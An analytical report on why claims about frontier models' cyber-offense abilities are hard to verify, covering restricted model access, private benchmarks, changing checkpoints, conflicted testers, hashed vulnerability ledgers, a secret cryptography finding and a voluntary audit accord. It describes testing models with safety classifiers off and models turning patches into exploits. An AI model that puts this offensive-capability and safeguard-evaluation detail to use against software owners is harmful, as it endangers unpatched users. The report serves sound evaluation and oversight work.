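An outsider checking Anthropic's June comparison would have needed the flaws Amazon had used, Anthropic's prompts and access to Fable 5. Neither company had published the flaws or the prompts, and Fable 5 was offline until July. Most claims about which model is best at hacking are hard to check for similar reasons. Some of the secrecy protects people who use software with unrepaired flaws, but some of the missing information would do little to help an attacker.

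### Getting hold of the model

An outsider can't test a model that the developer has restricted. The April replications left out Mythos Preview for this reason, and curl's founder had to rely on a scan that someone else ran.

Restricting access to a model also makes otherwise open tests harder to check. Lee and Brumley put the full records of their ExploitBench runs online, but Epoch AI notes that the version of Mythos Preview given to partners is missing, so it had to take that model's scores from the benchmark's website. Lee and Brumley checked the missing transcripts themselves, which means the result doesn't rest on Anthropic's word alone. But without those transcripts, readers can't study how Mythos Preview succeeded, only how the public models failed.

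Outsiders can't reliably check a developer's scores for a restricted model by testing its public version. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but when a tester gives it cyber tasks, its classifiers will block many of them or send them to Opus 4.8. A low score would therefore not refute Anthropic's high scores for Mythos 5, and the tester can't switch the classifiers off to test the underlying model directly.

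Refusals can also make testing more expensive. The programmer behind *Will It Mythos?*, on the blog *I've done some things*, had to pay for developer access to Google's models, although an existing subscription would otherwise have covered the tests.

### Unpublished tests and harnesses

Moonshot's claim that it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability depends on an in-house exploit test that nobody else can run. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz evaluation is also private, and it is the main evidence that Opus 5 finds flaws almost as well as Mythos 5.

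A published chart may not help much if the test behind it is secret. XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, compared six models on its own test of web exploits and reported the odds of success (successes divided by failures). Odds exaggerate differences between strong models. For example, a rise in the success rate from 80% to 90% raises the odds from 4 to 9. Epoch AI converted XBOW's figures back into success rates but could not confirm further details of the test with the company.

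Epoch AI got a more useful answer from Irregular, which confirmed in June that different developers' scores on CyScenarioBench were comparable. In July, however, Anthropic published a score for Mythos 5 ten points higher than the model's June score. Irregular's answer may have been correct at the time, but outsiders can't tell what changed afterwards or whether other developers' scores would have risen too.

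Developers also leave out details of how they ran the model. Carlini and colleagues described their harness for Mythos Preview in fair detail, but they summarised the opening prompt instead of printing it, so readers can't check it for hints. The programmer behind *Will It Mythos?* suspected that Mythos had better tools, such as a debugger, and did not try to match them. A model may therefore have failed the programmer's test because it was worse than Mythos at finding flaws, or only because it had worse tools.

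### Secret flaws and changing models

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding details of unrepaired flaws made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They also said the exploits they could discuss were the simplest ones. If so, Mythos Preview is better at writing exploits than the public examples show. But readers have to trust Anthropic about that, because it is withholding the examples that would prove it.

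Checking is also hard because a model can change while its name stays the same. After publishing its first results, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones twice as often. The institute noted that a notable jump in ability doesn't always require a new release. So an outsider who fails to reproduce a published score may have found a false claim, or may have tested a different checkpoint. Downloaded open-weight models avoid this problem because their files don't change.

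### Testers with something at stake

The people best able to test these models often have a commercial interest in the results. AISLE, Vidoc and Semgrep sell security products, and their conclusions suited their businesses. Companies with access to Mythos Preview had a different conflict of interest, because Anthropic supplied the model and the credits to run it.

Anthropic also limited what its partners could share. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* quotes a critic who argued that no organisation should be contractually barred from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic later relaxed the rules, and The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* says financial regulators had privately pressed for findings to be shared more widely. While the stricter rules applied, outsiders could not infer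 from a partner's silence how much Mythos Preview had found.

Testers who depend on a developer don't always praise its model. Stenberg relied on others for his Mythos scan and still described the excitement about the model as marketing. But he had less reason to flatter Anthropic, because he had no product to sell to its customers and no continuing access to lose.

### What government testers can establish

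Government institutes can overcome more of these obstacles than anyone else. AISI has tested closed models from both Anthropic and OpenAI with safeguards off or refusals reduced, and it can run them in the same harness with the same token limit to see which does better on a task. Developers can rarely make this comparison because they have access without safeguards only to their own models.

AISI can test closed models this way only if developers cooperate, and the developers choose which checkpoint to provide. AISI's first Mythos Preview results were for a weaker version than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Test conditions can also create small differences between models. GPT-5.5 fell short of Mythos Preview on one of AISI's longest tasks under a tight token limit, but solved it on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

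Outsiders also have to trust some of AISI's judgements. It measures ability by how long a task would take a human expert, but it has timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. AISI is open about this, so readers can decide how much weight to give the results. Unpublished government tests, such as the American ones on Fable 5 in June, may help officials make decisions, but outsiders can't use them to check a claim.

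### Partners' reports and published test runs

Partners can establish whether a model finds real flaws in software its owners know well, which benchmarks can't do. Epoch AI collected several partners' reports on Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

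These reports are credible evidence that the models are useful, but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview is unique. Palo Alto Networks described a group of models that included OpenAI's. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said Mythos Preview was better than earlier models, but that doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model's ability and how much from the extra money spent on searching. Partners that found nothing interesting may also have had less reason to write about it.

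Public benchmarks are better suited to comparisons, especially if the testers publish every run. Epoch AI used the ExploitBench records to rescore the public models by its own rule. For each flaw, it took the better of a model's results with and without encouragement to continue, so its figures differ slightly from those on the benchmark's website. Anyone who disagrees with that rule can apply another. However, later models can train on published tasks and transcripts, so a public benchmark is most informative when it is new.

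### Waiting for the flaws to become public

Secrecy about a vulnerability is usually temporary. Anthropic reports flaws privately, gives maintainers time to fix them and then publishes the details. Anthropic (2026) tracks this work on a public dashboard, which showed the following totals on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
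| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but they reviewed only 17% of the total. Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings, so the rest may be less reliable. The 94% also includes flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Valid findings also aren't always vulnerabilities. Most of the faults that Anthropic's scanner reported in curl were real, but few were vulnerabilities by the curl team's standards.

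About 63% of the reports to maintainers had not gone through the firms' review, and Anthropic warns that these may include false alarms. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of valid findings, although patches take a long time to appear. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws.

The dashboard is good evidence that Claude models find many real flaws. But its totals combine Mythos Preview's findings with those of other Claude models, so they do little to show that Mythos Preview finds flaws other models can't.

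Outsiders can run their own comparisons once details of the flaws are published. *Will It Mythos?*, for example, used nine flaws from Anthropic's disclosure page. Such a test works only for models that finished training before the details came out, so if outsiders wait long after publication, they have fewer current models to test.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a usual deadline of 90 days after the report for making a flaw public. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the deadline will drop to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or sooner if a patch comes out. Anthropic will generally hold back the full technical details for 30 days after a patch, so that users have time to install it.

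### What a published hash proves

While a flaw is still secret, Anthropic can publish a hash of its report. A hash is a short code that can be computed from any file. The same file always gives the same code, but nobody knows a practical way to work out the file from the code, or to make a different file that gives the same code.

Suppose Ana says on Monday that she knows the score of Saturday's football match. She writes "2–1" and a page of reasons in a file, then posts the file's hash, a code computed from its contents. On Sunday she publishes the file, and her friends confirm that it produces the same hash. They now know that Ana had this text on Monday and hasn't changed it since.

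They don't know that Ana is good at predicting football. She could have copied the prediction from someone else, or posted hashes of 20 different scores and opened only the correct one. Before Sunday, they couldn't even be sure that the file contained a prediction. The page of reasons made the prediction harder to work out from the hash. If Ana had hashed only the score, a friend could have hashed every likely score until one matched.

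Carlini and colleagues accept the same limitation, writing that their hashed files "could be empty". Their April post claims thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but its appendix lists 15 hashes, covering such things as browser exploits and flaws in cryptography libraries. Even if all 15 files are exactly as described, they will directly confirm only a tiny part of the claim.

The researchers promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. For a flaw reported on the day of the post, the deadline was 20 August. But the post doesn't say when Anthropic reported each flaw, so an outsider can't tell from the post whether a particular document is overdue.

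Anthropic has since built a much larger ledger, with 7,349 entries at the start of November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the company marks the entries it withdraws and never removes a hash. This makes it harder to hide mistakes, as if Ana had to leave all 20 of her codes on display. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the contents stay secret. Readers can count the withdrawn entries but can't see what was wrong with these ones.

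Hashes also can't reveal duplicates, because two reports of the same flaw will have different hashes if even one word differs. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many of its reports duplicated others.

The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or published the hash. To prove that Anthropic had a report by a certain date, an outsider would need a copy of the page saved by then.

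Once Anthropic reveals a report, anyone can check it against the hash and follow the steps to reproduce the flaw. These checks can prove that the flaw was real and that Anthropic knew about it by the time the hash appeared. But Anthropic's list of what each hashed record contains doesn't include which model found the flaw, how many attempts it needed or what they cost. Without those details, even a fully revealed report can't show that the model had a distinctive capability.

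### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI made a claim on 5 December that is even harder to check. They said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

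Governments had already confirmed part of the story. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three US agencies said AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The agencies added that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid.

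Whitehouse's confirmation is valuable because the centre has expert staff and no AI model to sell. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not identify the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. It is unclear whether British experts reproduced the work or reviewed an American account of it.

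The public evidence therefore supports the claim that a real weakness exists much better than it supports any claim about the models. The joint statement doesn't include how much of the work the models did and how much the researchers did, or whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, the ability was not unique to either company, but outsiders can't tell without the dates and methods. The statement contains no hash, so the companies could not use it later to prove what they knew on 5 December.

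Anthropic was much more open about two cryptographic results in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The company could publish both attacks because neither affected any system in use.

Some published attacks are still difficult to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, says the HAWK attack is very easy to verify because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to verify because it only makes an attack faster. A computer-checked proof could help, but experts would still need to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

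### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an AI safety accord with President Trump. The accord calls for technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, although *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that it was described as "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

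The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to the following dates in December.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
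| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

None of these commitments mentions comparisons with other companies' models, a date for the auditors to finish, or publication of the results.

An auditor could still check some of the facts behind a comparison. With enough access, it could confirm that Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training, or that a published score came from the checkpoint the company named. To confirm that no other model had the same ability, the auditor would also need access to versions of competitors' models without safeguards. Moonshot has not signed the accord, but an auditor could easily test its open-weight models without its help.

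Each company will also hire its own auditor, so the auditor will depend on its client for payment and access. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, but their work is still useful when they follow common standards. The dated commitments let each company set its own minimum standards for safety controls, so two auditors could each approve their client's safeguards after checking very different things.

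### How much secrecy is justified

The case for secrecy is strongest for unpatched flaws. An attacker who knows where a flaw is can start work on an exploit immediately, while the maintainer has to write a patch and wait for users to install it. Carlini and colleagues argue that known flaws can be even more dangerous than undiscovered ones, because attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw and many systems remain unpatched. Mythos Preview turned some patches into working exploits without human help, in one case in under a day for less than $2,000. This supports Anthropic's policy of delaying technical details even after a patch is available.

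Cryptography may justify a longer delay. A software maker can send out a patch in days, but organisations need years to replace the encryption in all their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, and Britain's timetable sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The companies argue that stopping the research wouldn't help, because others could make the same discoveries.

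That argument also counts against long secrecy. If hostile researchers can find the same weaknesses, withholding the details protects people only until that happens. Defenders who don't know which algorithms are affected also can't easily decide which systems to replace first. The US and British agencies reduced this problem by telling organisations to adopt the newer standards, which do not have the weaknesses, and organisations can do this without knowing the method.

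Secrecy is also a political problem. Developers use claims about exceptional ability to justify restricting a model, and the US government used a similar claim to suspend one. In both cases, customers lose access and competitors may gain or lose a lot of money. The people affected can't properly challenge the decision if the evidence is secret, and a developer benefits from the publicity whether or not its claim is accurate.

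Much of the information outsiders need would do little to help attackers. Anthropic could say which Claude model found each flaw, how many attempts it made and how many false alarms it raised without describing any unpatched vulnerabilities. Moonshot could publish the number of tasks in its exploit test without releasing the tasks. Developers have a reason to keep test questions private, because future models might train on them, but that reason doesn't apply to sample sizes, token limits or the name of the checkpoint.
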